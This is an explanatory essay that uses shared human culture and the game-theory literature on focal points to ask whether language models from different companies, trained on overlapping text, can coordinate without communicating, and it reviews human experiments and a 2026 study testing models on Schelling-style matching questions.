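# Shared human culture as an analogy for shared pretraining in the coordination of AI agents

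## The argument from shared culture to shared training text

People who grew up in the same place can often coordinate without speaking, because each can guess what will seem obvious to the other. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and software agents that carry out tasks for users, learn from enormous collections of human writing, and different companies' collections overlap a good deal. Some people conclude that models from different companies should be able to coordinate in the same way. Such models already work together. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of coding software in which models from several providers write one program.

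The basic ideas come from game theory. Suppose two friends want to have dinner together and like two restaurants, Luigi's and Fabio's, equally well, but cannot contact each other to choose one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out their payoffs as follows, with one friend choosing the row and the other the column.

| | Luigi's | Fabio's |
|---|---|---|
| **Luigi's** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
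| **Fabio's** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a coordination game, in which all players gain by choosing actions that fit together and more than one combination fits. The actions need not be identical. When a phone call drops, one person has to ring back and the other has to wait, because if both ring, both hear the engaged tone. A pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium if neither player would gain by switching alone. The dinner game has two equilibria in which neither player chooses at random. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* that the theory alone does not predict which of several equilibria the players will reach.

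If the friends end up in different restaurants, they have miscoordinated. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) uses the term for agents that share a clear objective but cannot align their behaviour to achieve it. The definition requires the agents to have identical preferences over outcomes. Two members of a relay team meet this requirement because they win or lose together, but two runners who both want the only gold medal each prefer a different winner.

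A population that repeatedly faces the same problem can settle it with a convention. The philosopher David Lewis published his definition of convention in 1969, and *Common Knowledge, Salience and Convention* (Cubitt and Sugden, 2003) describes him as widely credited with the first rigorous analysis of the idea. In his account, a regularity in people's behaviour is a convention if everyone conforms to it, everyone expects everyone else to conform, everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions, and everyone wants full conformity so long as at least all but one conform. There must also be an alternative regularity, incompatible with the first, that people would have been just as willing to follow on the same terms. For example, driving on the right is a convention because driving on the left would also have worked. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) identifies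 this arbitrariness as part of the core that later work has kept.

Lewis added that all of this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. If both friends have privately read a rave review of Luigi's, but neither knows that the other has read it, neither can count on the review to bring the other there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Ken Binmore and Richard Moore among the critics of this requirement. It also reports Tyler Burge's case of an isolated people who believe theirs is the only possible language. Burge argues that they still speak it by convention. If the critics are right, a convention can exist with less mutual knowledge than Lewis required, which makes it easier to imagine language models following one.

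Conventions help people who have met the situation before. For first encounters, the economist Thomas Schelling described focal points in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A focal point is an option on which players converge because it stands out and each expects it to stand out to the other. Salience is how strongly an option stands out to a given player. In Schelling's example, which *Focal points and the power of implicit shared salience* (2025) quotes, a couple lose each other in a department store with no prior understanding about where to meet. Each thinks of a place so obvious that each feels sure the other is sure of it too. The place needs no deeper merit. "Any key that is mutually recognized as the key becomes the key", Schelling wrote, in a passage that the blogger Colwell reproduces.

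### The inference, step by step

A company builds a language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across a very large body of mostly human text. It picks up grammar, facts and a good sense of what people tend to write in different circumstances. In post-training, the company shapes the model's behaviour with its own examples, feedback and rewards. One common method turns people's judgements of the model's answers into a reward signal. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) describes this method as explicit training to be a cooperative communication partner. Different companies' training overlaps mostly in pretraining.

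With that in place, the argument runs:

1. People who share a culture miscoordinate less with one another than people who do not.
2. A shared culture has this effect because it gives people common expectations.
3. Language models from different companies learned from much the same text, and that text records a great deal of human culture.
4. Those models therefore have common expectations.
5. So they will miscoordinate less with one another.

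Economists have defended something close to premise 2. Leeson, Coyne and Boettke argue that focal points reduce uncertainty by aligning how people expect each other to respond. They trace the idea to David Hume's example of two people who row a boat together without having promised to.

The argument depends mostly on the step from premise 3 to premise 4, which relies on an ambiguity in "common expectations." The phrase can mean that the same answer comes first to both parties, or that each party expects the other to give that answer. Schelling's couple need the second kind of expectation. A body of text could give two models the same first answer without giving either any grounds for predicting what the other will do. If premise 2 is about expectations of others while premise 4 is only about similar answers, the conclusion does not follow.

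The conclusion is also unclear about what "less" is compared with. One natural baseline is the older kind of AI agent, which learns a game from nothing by trial and error. Hayler and colleagues note that such agents have had difficulty exploiting what labels mean, whereas a language model reads a description of the game and can use a phrase like "big red arrow" as an extra clue. Compared with those older agents, the conclusion is modest and fairly plausible. It becomes a much bigger claim if "less" is taken to mean "reliably" or "as well as people from the same town". The extra clues can also do harm, since an option that stands out for its meaning may compete with one that stands out for its payoff.

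Few people have argued for the inference at length, but some lean towards it. One experimenter, who asked reasoning models from five companies to match each other's answers, had a hunch that they would do particularly well because the task seems closely related to predicting the next word and the models had presumably learned from much of the same data. They did worse than the experimenter expected. Hammond and colleagues write, more cautiously, that AI systems may have less trouble reasoning about each other when they descend from the same base model, as many now do. Such systems are much more closely related than two models whose makers collected many of the same web pages. The same report describes an experiment in which even agents this closely related got in each other's way after being tuned to two countries' driving rules.

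Hammond and colleagues also expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about others. This reason for optimism doesn't depend on shared text. If agents have the same goal and can communicate, one can announce its move and the rest can follow. The argument from shared text matters most where communication takes too much time or too many resources, or where privacy rules it out.

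### What culture gives people

Shared culture helps people coordinate by giving them a common set of salient options, knowledge of who else shares it, and ways to make and correct conventions. There is no reason to expect a training corpus to transmit all three equally well.

Salient options seem the easiest part of a shared culture for training text to pass on. Human writing mentions Paris far more often than Vaduz, and a model trained to predict that writing will learn the difference. But Aharon and colleagues argue that models do not take part in a culture, and reflect its regularities only to the extent that the training data encode them and the prompt elicits them. A town's habits may hardly appear in print. People also rely on what they see and handle, and *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* raises the possibility that common ground, meaning what the parties to a conversation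 take each other to know and accept, depends on compatible ways of perceiving and categorising things. Post-training can also change which of several familiar options a company's model is most likely to choose.

Knowledge of who shares the stock is harder to get from training text. A Londoner who would say "under the clock at Waterloo" to another Londoner would not say it to a visitor from Texas, and can often tell the two apart by an accent or a remark about the weather. A corpus contains plenty of evidence about what different groups of people know, but much less about what another company's model will choose, and none about the behavior of models that did not exist when the text was collected. A prompt can help by naming the partner, but the model would still need an accurate picture of that partner's habits, and probably of its own, and training on the same text does not automatically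 provide either. Hayler and colleagues found models acting on shared conventions that did not exist, which is roughly what one would expect if the models had learned the stock but not who shares it.

Procedures are a mixed case. People settle on a way of doing things by trying it, watching the partner's response, asking, and repeating what worked. They also use repair, the steps by which speakers notice and correct a misunderstanding. Text contains many examples of this, so a model can learn what a clarifying question looks like, but whether it asks one at the right moment may depend more on post-training than on the corpus. Hammond and colleagues add that agents must recognise when there is something to coordinate on, and must connect their words to the same actions even if their tools have different interfaces.

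In some situations, agents cannot use any procedure to coordinate. In zero-shot coordination, agents trained independently by different developers meet without earlier communication or any chance to adapt. The formal version of the problem lets developers agree beforehand on a general rule for training their agents, provided the rule is not specific to any game. Such an agreement is more like a treaty than a shared culture. Without one, agents that must choose once and simultaneously can rely only on salient options and whatever they can work out about each other.

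### Why similar tendencies can still miss

Researchers need a measure of how well a group matches, and a common one is the coordination index, the probability that two randomly drawn players chose the same option. Let $n$ players choose from the same list, and let $m_j$ be the number who chose option $j$. Aharon and colleagues derive the index by drawing two players in turn. The chance that one player chose option $j$ is $m_j/n$. Of the $n-1$ players left, $m_j-1$ chose it too. Multiplying the two fractions and adding up over the options gives

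$$CI = \sum_j \frac{m_j(m_j-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

The normalised index is this figure times the number of options. Players who choose at random among five options match a fifth of the time on average, so a normalised value of 1 corresponds to chance and the maximum is 5. If 50 people choose among five restaurants and split 30, 10, 5, 3 and 2, the index is about 0.40 and the normalised index is about 2.0, or twice chance.

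Suppose two agents each choose between options A and B. One assigns A a probability of 0.6, and the other assigns it 0.4. Their tendencies are similar, since neither has a strong preference and adding up the smaller of their two probabilities for each option gives an overlap of 80%. If each agent chooses at random according to its own probabilities, they match with probability 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48, slightly less often than two coin tosses would. If each always picks the option it favours, they never match. Language models can be run either way, because the software around them can sample from the model's probabilities or always take the most likely word.

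| Chance that each agent chooses A | Overlap | Match rate if both sample | Match rate if both pick their favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 and 0.40 | 80% | 48% | 0% |
| 0.60 and 0.60 | 100% | 52% | 100% |
| 0.95 and 0.55 | 60% | 54.5% | 100% |

The agents in the bottom row are less similar to each other than those in the top row, but they coordinate better. Agents that each pick their favourite option only need to have the same favourite to coordinate, and overall similarity doesn't reliably predict that when two options are nearly tied. Shared training text may well make models similar overall, but the argument holds only if the text gives them the same favourite.

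Knowing each other's favourites is not enough for the 0.6 and 0.4 agents to coordinate. If each switches to the other's favourite, they still fail to match. Exactly one of them has to switch, and deciding which one is another coordination game, like deciding who calls back after a dropped phone call. They also need a rule about who gives way, which is the sort of thing a convention supplies.

A common signal can also help players coordinate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of the dinner game in which the friends prefer different restaurants, each getting 2 at the favourite and 1 at the other. If they randomise separately, as equilibrium requires, each can expect only 2/3, because they so often end up apart. If both follow a single coin toss, each can expect 3/2. Perhaps the most charitable version of the argument from shared text treats the corpus as a coin toss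 whose result every model has read. The models would still have to interpret that result in the same way, and Aharon and colleagues show that no unique focal point exists when one player finds the first of two equilibria far more salient and the other finds the second more salient. They add that players with different tastes may still converge on an option if it is the only one without indistinguishable twins, such as a single red door in a row of white ones.

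Tests of the argument should therefore separate self-play, which pairs an agent with itself or a copy, from cross-play, which pairs independently produced agents. Suppose ten runs of one company's model all choose A, and ten runs of another's all choose B. The runs always match in self-play and never match in cross-play. Pooling all twenty gives a coordination index of 180/380, or about 0.47, which is close to chance and doesn't show either result.

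## People who must match answers without talking

The argument's first premise is that people who share a culture coordinate better than people who do not. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which people who cannot talk to each other try to give the same answer to a question that has no right answer.

Schelling began this research in 1957 with some informal questions. *An Experiment on Intercultural Tacit Coordination* (Abitbol, 2009) reprints them with their results. In the simplest question, each person names heads or tails and wins if a partner names the same side. Of 42 people, 36 said heads. The coordination index, which is the chance that two people drawn at random from the group gave the same answer, is about 75%, compared with 50% for two people tossing coins.

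Other questions had many more possible answers. When Schelling let people write any positive number, 40% wrote 1. That gives a pair a 16% chance of both writing 1, while two people choosing blindly among all the numbers would have almost no chance of matching. Schelling also asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York City if they hadn't agreed on a place or a time. More than half chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all of them chose noon.

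The samples were small, with at most 42 people answering any question. A bigger problem is that everyone was trying to match, so the results don't show whether the 36 people said heads because they expected a partner to say it or just because that is what people say when someone mentions a coin.

### Picking, guessing and coordinating

*The Nature of Salience* (Mehta, Starmer and Sugden, 1994) supplied the missing comparison by putting questions like Schelling's to 178 people. Each person was randomly told either to "pick" any answer they liked or to "coordinate" by trying to give the same answer as an unseen partner. The pickers matched more often than chance, and the coordinators matched more often than the pickers. Among the coordinators, 87% said heads, 56% chose London in a question about cities, and 40% wrote the number 1, as Schelling's respondents had. A companion study of 120 people,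 *Focal Points in Pure Coordination Games* (Mehta et al., 1994), used games in which only the labels distinguished the options, and Abitbol reports that the results agreed.

A high score under "pick" may show only that people have similar tastes. Suppose 80 of 100 people choose the rose from a list of four flowers, whether or not they are trying to match. Pairs will match about 65% of the time under either instruction. Now suppose people told to pick one of four cities divide evenly among them, so pairs match about a quarter of the time, while 70 of 100 people told to coordinate choose the same city and the rest divide evenly among the other three. The coordinators match about half the time, less often than the flower pickers, but only the city question shows people changing their answers in order to match.

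The rise in agreement from "pick" to "coordinate" is therefore relevant to the ambiguity in "common expectations". Agreement when picking shows how often the same answer comes first to both people, while the rise shows how much they gain by taking each other into account. But the rise can understate their ability to do this, because a question on which 95% of pickers already agree leaves almost no room for improvement.

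*Explaining Focal Points* (Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues, 2010) reports two further experiments, one in Amsterdam and one in Nottingham. According to Aharon and colleagues, who later gave the same questions to language models, around 50 people took part, and each city had 14 questions with fixed lists of answers. The experiments included a third instruction, "guess", which was to predict what a randomly chosen partner would choose.

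Guessing matters because the option a partner is most likely to pick based on taste may not be the best one for matching. Suppose the list is Rome, Venice, Florence and Slough. Hardly anyone picks Slough or guesses that a partner has picked it. But two people trying to match might well choose it, since opinion is divided among the Italian cities and Slough is the only option outside Italy. If people's answers are the same under "coordinate" as under "guess", they may be matching by predicting each other's tastes, but if their answers move from Rome to Slough, they are reasoning in some other way.

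### How two people might reach the same answer

Mehta and colleagues distinguished three kinds of salience that could produce a match. An option has primary salience for a person who is drawn to it without any reason to prefer it, as when someone who likes canals picks Venice from the list of cities. It has secondary salience if the person chooses it believing that it has primary salience for others, as when someone picks Rome because they think most people would name it. It has Schelling salience if the person reaches it by a rule that would tend to produce matches if both people followed it, such as "take the odd one out", which leads to Slough.

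Secondary salience is the first step of a more general account, cognitive hierarchy theory, which sorts people by how many steps of reasoning they take about a partner. A level-0 player follows an impulse or chooses at random. A level-1 player makes the best reply to a level-0 player, a level-2 player makes the best reply to a level-1 player, and so on. If 40% of level-0 players choose Rome, 30% Venice, 25% Florence and 5% Slough, a level-1 player does best by choosing Rome. A level-2 player expects Rome and so also chooses it, as does every player at a higher level.

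Team reasoning can help people match answers without talking. A team reasoner asks "what should we choose?" instead of "what should I choose, given what you will do?" Thom, Afzal and Gold (2022) explain the difference in *Testing team reasoning* with an example from Schelling. Two players each see four cards, three marked 10 and one marked 9, and they earn the number on the card only if both take the same card. Each card has a different pattern on its hidden side, so the three tens are different cards, but the players cannot see the patterns. The cards are shuffled separately for each player, so the players cannot use position to match their choices either.

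A level-1 player assumes the partner chooses at random, so each card has a one in four chance of matching. A ten is then worth 2.5 on average and the nine 2.25, so the player takes a ten. A level-2 player expects the partner to take one of the three tens and does the same. But two players who both take a ten pick the same card only a third of the time and average about 3.3 each. If both take the nine, they get 9 each. A team reasoner compares these joint plans and takes the nine.

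The unique option is not always the best choice. Thom and colleagues contrast five tens and a 9 with five tens and a 1. In the second case, two players who both choose the 1 are sure to match but get only 1, whereas two who each choose a ten at random can expect 2. A careful team reasoner therefore picks a ten, while a naive one picks the 1 because it is the odd one out.

The evidence doesn't settle which account is right. Bardsley and colleagues ran two experiments, one of which strongly supported team reasoning while the other supported cognitive hierarchy theory. Aharon and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5.2, sort the human answers by what made them stand out. In Amsterdam, people leaned towards extreme options when told to "pick" or "guess". When told to "coordinate", they moved towards options that stood out by lacking a feature the others had, and they matched more often. These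 changes are hard to explain if people were only making best replies to each other's tastes. The Nottingham choices were more mixed and included unique, central and extreme options. The sorting is rough evidence, since what counts as extreme in a list of words is partly a matter of judgement.

Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2019), in *Focal points and payoff information in tacit bargaining*, describe a more awkward pair of results from Faillo and colleagues. Players had three options and earned money only if they chose the same one. In one game, the options paid the two players 10 and 9, 9 and 10, or 9 and 8. Only 5.6% chose the third option, even though it was unique. This fits reasoning by levels. When the experimenters raised the 8 to 9, so that the third option paid both players equally, 69% chose it, although reasoning by levels predicts that nobody above level 0 would. Apparently the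 same sort of people can reason in either way, depending on quite small details of the options.

The players in those games also disagreed slightly about which match was best. Isoni and colleagues report that such conflicts reliably make focal points less useful. In one set of experiments, a 2% difference between the players' payoffs was enough to make them match less often than if they had chosen at random. Success with heads or Grand Central is therefore a poor guide to how well people match when they want to meet but prefer different places.

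Some of the apparent evidence for team reasoning may also have a simpler explanation. *Focal Points Revisited* (2017) points out that players could be making the best reply to a partner who chooses at random. If matching on one option pays 2 and matching on the other pays 1, such players will all choose the first without any team reasoning.

Thom and colleagues tested more directly whether a stronger sense of belonging together leads to more team reasoning. In their first experiment, 632 British and American students played online with strangers. The researchers tried to create a feeling of "we" in half the pairs, for instance by matching partners on nationality and political preference and reminding them of it. This did not have the expected effect. People who felt closer to their partner did make more choices consistent with team reasoning, but the correlation was only 0.18, so closeness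 accounted for about 3% of the variation.

In their second experiment, some people played with a friend they had brought to the laboratory and others with a stranger. The researchers grouped players by their patterns of choice and classified 46.4% of strangers, but only 20.6% of friends, as using a team-reasoning strategy. They suggest that friends were trying to predict each other's choices from what they knew about each other. They decided on this analysis after seeing the main results, so the explanation is tentative. If it is right, people who have more in common may coordinate by a different method from the one strangers use.

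### Culture or the structure of the options

Some focal points require very little culture. Anyone who can read the numerals will notice the only nine among several tens, and people from any culture can find the middle of a row. Grand Central Station is a focal point only for people who know New York. Many other focal points depend partly on culture. The upper-left square of a grid stands out because it is a corner, but also because English readers start there, while Arabic readers start at the upper right.

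Abitbol describes how culture could contribute to all three kinds of salience. People with similar experience may notice the same features, which would give them similar first impulses. They may also hold similar beliefs about which answers are common in their community and know the same rules for choosing. Each of these effects would make a culturally mixed group match less often than a homogeneous one.

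To test this, Abitbol asked 199 users of the TED Talks website versions of Schelling's questions. The users came from 45 countries, and no country accounted for more than 8% of them.

| Question | Schelling's respondents | Abitbol's respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Heads or tails | Heads, 86% | Heads, 69% |
| One square in a grid of sixteen | Upper left, 59% | Upper left, 18% |
| Any positive number | 1, 40% | 7, 16%; 2, 14%; 1, 8% |
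| Time of a meeting | Noon, virtually all | Noon, 30% |
| A sum of money | 1 million, 29% | 1 million, 26% |
| $100 divided into two piles | 50/50, 88% | 50/50, 83% |
| Meeting point on a map | Bridge, 88% | Bridge, 25% |

Abitbol concluded that the results could not confirm the cultural prediction and cast some doubt on purely cultural explanations of focal points. The mixed group still did better than chance, and there were almost no significant differences between the cultures within it. One of the nine tests, on the time of the meeting, had a p-value of 0.048, just under the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. With nine independent tests, there is about a 37% chance that at least one will fall under that threshold by luck.

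But those tests only compared cultures within the mixed sample, where agreement was often much lower than among Schelling's respondents. The percentages can also make the loss of matching look smaller than it was. In Schelling's group, 40% chose the number 1, so a pair had a 16% chance of matching on it. In the mixed group, the three most popular numbers drew 38% in total, but this was split 16%, 14% and 8%, so a pair had only about a 5% chance of matching on any of them. For heads or tails, a 69% majority means that pairs match about 57% of the time, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

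The falls are harder to attribute to cultural difference. The even division of $100 held up well, as one might expect of an answer that follows from the structure of the problem. But the million also held up well, and it looks more like a habit. The bridge did badly even though everyone had the same map. Other changes may partly explain the falls. Abitbol's respondents answered online with no money at stake, and some may just have picked a favourite number. For the grid, they had to remember a square and mark it on the next page. But they all read English and used the same website, so a more varied group might have done even worse.

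In one condition of the same experiment, respondents knew that their partner would be "from another culture", and they did not match significantly more or less often than the rest. These results show that a mixed group can find focal points, but they don't measure how much a common culture would have helped. Testing the first premise would require homogeneous and mixed groups to answer the same questions under the same conditions.

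### When a common first impulse leads to the worse option

Kets and Sandroni (2020) turn the cultural explanation into a mathematical model in *A Theory of Strategic Uncertainty and Cultural Diversity*. Each player chooses between two actions, High and Low, and has a private first impulse towards one of them. The player then works out the best reply to others who follow their own impulses, then the best reply to others who have made that same adjustment, and so on until there is no reason to change again.

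Culture affects only the first impulses. In each cultural group one action is culturally salient, which means that a proportion $q$ of the members, more than half, have an impulse towards it. Nobody is sure which action that is, but a player's own impulse is a clue. Two members of the same group have the same impulse if both feel the salient one or both feel the other, so a player expects this share of the group to agree:

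$$Q_{in} = q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

For members of the other group, the expected share is

$$Q_{out} = \frac{d}{2} + (1-d)\,Q_{in}$$

where $d$ is the cultural distance between the groups. At a distance near 0, the same action is almost always salient in both. At a distance near 1, knowing what is salient in one group says almost nothing about the other. Take $q = 0.9$ and $d = 0.5$. A player then expects 82% of the home group to have the same impulse, but only 66% of the other group. In a society divided equally between the two groups, the average is 74%.

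If High and Low are about equally good, everyone follows their first impulse. Two randomly chosen people then match 82% of the time in the homogeneous society and 74% of the time in the mixed one, so the first premise of the argument holds in the model.

The result changes when one action is clearly better. In Kets and Sandroni's example, High is better for everyone, and it is a player's best reply if they expect at least 20% of people to choose it. With the figures above, a player in the homogeneous society who has an impulse towards Low expects only 18% to have an impulse towards High, so stays with Low. In the mixed society, the same player expects 26% and switches to High. Players with an impulse towards High have no reason to switch, so everyone in the mixed society ends up choosing the better action. In the homogeneous society, 90% choose the worse action when Low is culturally salient.

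Kets and Sandroni call this inefficient lock-in. People are confident about what their neighbours will do, so each has good reason to choose the same option, even though they would all prefer to switch together. In this example the homogeneous society also matches less often, because its members still follow their impulses and a tenth of them have the minority impulse. So the first premise holds in the model only when the options are similar in value.

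Kets and Sandroni cite work in psychology, sociology and anthropology to support their model's assumption that first impulses are correlated within a culture, but they do not test it. They also say that cultural distance and the strength of a culture are difficult to measure. Players in the model can see which group everyone belongs to, which people often can't do in real life.

In the model, payoffs have the most influence over what people do when the minority is sizeable but well short of half the population, so more diversity does not always increase that influence. Members of the majority can follow their own impulses when the minority is tiny, because it hardly changes what they expect. A minority close to half the population is large enough for its members to rely on one another.

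## Language models given the same matching questions

Aharon and colleagues gave more than 20 language models the questions that Bardsley and colleagues had used in Amsterdam and Nottingham. They kept the three instructions ("pick", "guess" and "coordinate"), which makes it possible to check whether models that give the same answer are trying to match or would have given it anyway.

Their main results come from seven models that anyone can download and run: three versions of Meta's Llama, two of Alibaba's Qwen and two sizes of OpenAI's GPT-oss. All seven came out in 2024 or 2025 and are well behind today's strongest systems. One of the Nottingham questions offered Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening, each worth 10 points. In the "coordinate" condition, the prompt described the partner as another language model, and both would get the points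 only if they chose the same option. Models tend to favour the first option in a list, so the researchers shuffled each list into three orders and ran each question 30 times per order, for 90 runs in total.

They then pooled the seven models' answers and calculated the normalised coordination index, where a score of 1 is chance level. If every model contributed 90 answers to a question, about 35% of the pairs of answers in the pool would come from one company and 65% from two. The pooled score therefore mostly measures cross-play, but it also includes a good deal of self-play.

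By this score, the models matched more often than people under "pick". The gap shrank under "guess" and "coordinate". Under "coordinate", the models matched about as often as people in Amsterdam but clearly less often than people in Nottingham. The researchers also calculated separate scores for Llama and Qwen, pooling only the versions within each family and averaging over the questions.

| City and instruction | People | Llama | Qwen |
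|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Amsterdam, rise from pick to coordinate | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |
| Nottingham, rise from pick to coordinate | 0.98 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

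Llama scored higher than people in Nottingham and Qwen came very close to them, so their individual scores don't explain why the pooled score was clearly lower than people's. Either GPT-oss did badly, or the model families chose different answers from each other, or both.

### Agreeing without trying to agree

The models' lead under "pick" means less than it seems to, because the human score comes from about 50 people, each with their own tastes. Running one model 90 times is more like asking the same person 90 times, and that person could easily keep naming the same flower. The three Llama versions are separate models, but they are closely related.

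The rise in scores from "pick" to "coordinate" is more informative. People's scores rose by 65% in Amsterdam and 82% in Nottingham. Llama's rose by 11% and 13%, and Qwen's by about 8% in both cities. The models' scores could have risen much further. Both families started at about 2, and the Nottingham questions that Aharon and colleagues discuss in detail have five options, so the maximum is 5.

One question, which offered a choice of winning champagne, chocolate, money, nothing or a trophy, shows the difference especially well. People told to pick spread their choices according to taste and scored 1.46, which means that two of them matched about 29% of the time. When told to coordinate, they overwhelmingly chose money and scored 4.33, or about 87%. The models matched at nearly the same rate under both instructions. They scored 2.80 (about 56%) under "pick", mostly choosing chocolate or money,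 and 2.71 (about 54%) under "coordinate", when chocolate was their most common choice. Under "guess" they matched 38% of the time.

So on these questions the models' answers mostly vary little, and the models coordinate only slightly. The low variation is still useful to anyone who needs two copies of a model to agree. Aharon and colleagues found that models from one family matched much better than a mixed group, which they attribute to the low diversity of the family's answers. But low variation is little evidence that models from different companies have the kind of expectations about each other that Schelling's couple needed.

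### Taking the first item on the list

Another Nottingham question listed Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. People who were trying to match chose Florida by a large margin, perhaps because of its beaches and theme parks, and scored 2.88. The models showed no clear preference among the places and chose the first option almost every time. If three shuffled orders each start with a different place, a model that always chooses the first option will split its answers evenly among those three places, and two of its runs will match only about a third of the time.

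The models often justified this habit by predicting that another language model would probably choose the first option too. Aharon and colleagues call the rule largely uninformative, which seems a little harsh, because the prediction was often right and the prompt did not mention that the order might differ. Two agents following the rule would match every time if they received the same list in the same order. The rule fails when two companies' software presents the options in different orders, which neither model can detect from its own prompt.

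The researchers found no clear improvement when they raised GPT-oss's reasoning setting from low to medium to high. In the logs, longer reasoning often produced a convoluted rationale for choosing the first item on the list. They contrast this with earlier evidence that people coordinate better when they can reason more about the task. One possible explanation is that longer reasoning turns up many candidates for "the obvious answer" without giving the model a way to tell which one its partner will choose.

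Another list contained the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000. People guessing a partner's choice mostly chose 2000, the only year popularly seen as the start of a new millennium. Many of the models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number. That does make it stand out, and two mathematicians might match on it, but few people would notice that it is prime.

Aharon and colleagues sorted the choices of GPT-oss-120B, the larger of the two OpenAI models, the same way as the human ones. In Nottingham, the model favoured central options, those with the rest of the list roughly symmetrical around them, while people's choices were more mixed. The researchers suggest that this may explain the poor Nottingham results. It may be part of the explanation, but it is somewhat hard to reconcile with the habit of taking the first item.

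### Asking for the choice of a person from Nottingham

A developer who cannot choose the partner's model can still try to improve matching by adding to the prompt. Aharon and colleagues tried three additions. The "saliency" prompt recommended an option entirely different from the others. The "all-features" prompt explained and ranked four ways an option can stand out. The "culture" prompt asked the model to choose as a local person would. Its "coordinate" version for Nottingham asked the model to play someone from the city, paired with a human also from there, and to choose the activity or object that both would like.

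These are the scores under "coordinate":

| Prompt | Llama, Amsterdam | Qwen, Amsterdam | Llama, Nottingham | Qwen, Nottingham |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No addition | 2.24 | 1.92 | 2.50 | 2.14 |
| Culture | 2.59 | 2.80 | 2.66 | 2.31 |
| Saliency | 2.39 | 2.17 | 2.29 | 1.69 |
| All-features | 2.17 | 2.08 | 2.05 | 1.77 |
| People, for comparison | 1.85 | 1.85 | 2.18 | 2.18 |

The culture prompt raised both families' scores in both cities and brought the mixed group of models up to the human level or above. The saliency and all-features prompts made little difference to the mixed group, and in Nottingham they lowered the scores of both families.

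Focal points are usually distinctive options, but asking models to choose a distinctive option can fail because almost any option is distinctive in some respect. In the list of times, Saturday night is the only Saturday, Monday morning the only morning and Friday lunchtime the only mealtime. The instruction works when one difference is much more obvious than the rest. On the list of North American places, it moved the models to Ontario, the only one outside the United States, and they scored 2.86 under "coordinate", very close to the human score of 2.88. But the people had matched on Florida, so models can match one another as well as people do and still fail to match people.

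On the list of times, the models mostly split between two answers without the culture prompt. With it, they chose Saturday night in nearly all cases and scored 4.74, so two runs matched about 95% of the time. People had also overwhelmingly chosen Saturday night. The models evidently had the relevant knowledge already but did not use it by default, which is roughly how Aharon and colleagues interpret the result.

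Another possibility is that the models didn't neglect what they knew about human culture, but lacked a reason to think their partner would draw on it. The ordinary prompt described the partner as a language model, and the culture prompt changed it to a person from Nottingham. A language model has no Saturday nights, so it isn't obvious why a player should expect one to choose Saturday night. Separating these explanations would take a prompt that kept the language model as partner but mentioned Nottingham, or one that introduced a human partner without naming a town.

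The culture prompt also seems to narrow the models' answers more than it improves their reasoning about a partner. On the list of times, the models scored 4.67 with the culture prompt even under "pick", when matching earned them nothing. With the culture prompt, Qwen averaged 2.98 on the Amsterdam questions under "pick" and 2.80 under "coordinate".

Every model in the experiment received the same addition to its prompt. This matters for the argument from shared text because the training corpus may have supplied the knowledge that people like Saturday nights, but the researchers told all the models to use that knowledge and whose habits to imagine. The prompt gave the models a common signal, like a coin toss that both players can see. When agents from two companies meet in ordinary use, one may have instructions to act for a customer in Nottingham and the other for a customer in Amsterdam,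 or neither may have any such instruction. Developers could agree on a standard town for their agents to imagine when they have no other guidance. This convention would be easy to adopt, but developers would have to create it because the corpus does not contain it.

The prompt did not help with the list of places, apparently because the models found people's preference for Florida too hard to identify. It could also lead a model to use the wrong local knowledge. With high reasoning, GPT-oss-120B often chose 1978 from the list of years because Nottingham Forest, the local football club, won the league that year. It chose red from a list of colours because the club plays in red. Many people in Nottingham know these facts, but they would also need to expect a stranger to choose on that basis, and the human answers suggest that most did not expect this for the years.

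### Matching people rather than other models

Aharon and colleagues also tested whether GPT-oss-120B chose the same things as people. They drew 50 answers each from people, the model and the two combined, and compared the combined group's index with the human group's. In the "coordinate" condition, with nothing added to the prompt, the combined group's index was lower by 0.54 in Amsterdam and 0.87 in Nottingham.

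It is worth working out how bad this is. People in Nottingham scored 2.18, so the combined group scored about 1.31. If the group was half people and half model answers, then a quarter of its pairs were two people, a quarter were two model answers and half were one of each. Replacing the model with players who choose at random, and so match anyone at the chance level of 1, would give

$$\tfrac{1}{4}(2.18) + \tfrac{1}{4}(1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1) \approx 1.30$$

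A person from Nottingham trying to match would have done about as well with a partner who chose at random as with the model. The model could not have been a noticeably better partner, because any set of answers scores at least about 1 with itself, which leaves a score no higher than chance for the mixed pairs. GPT-oss therefore probably contributed to the weak pooled score in Nottingham.

With the culture prompt, the losses shrank to 0.09 in Amsterdam and 0.49 in Nottingham. The model's answers were then a fairly good fit for people in Amsterdam and a mediocre one for people in Nottingham.

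GPT-oss-120B did much better with people in the Bargaining Table, a game in which the layout of a board suggests the answer. Each player has a square on a nine-by-nine grid scattered with discs of different values. Without communicating, each player assigns every disc to one of the two squares. If they choose the same square for a disc, the owner of that square gets the disc's value. If they choose different squares, each loses a fifth of its value. An easy rule is to assign each disc to the nearer square.

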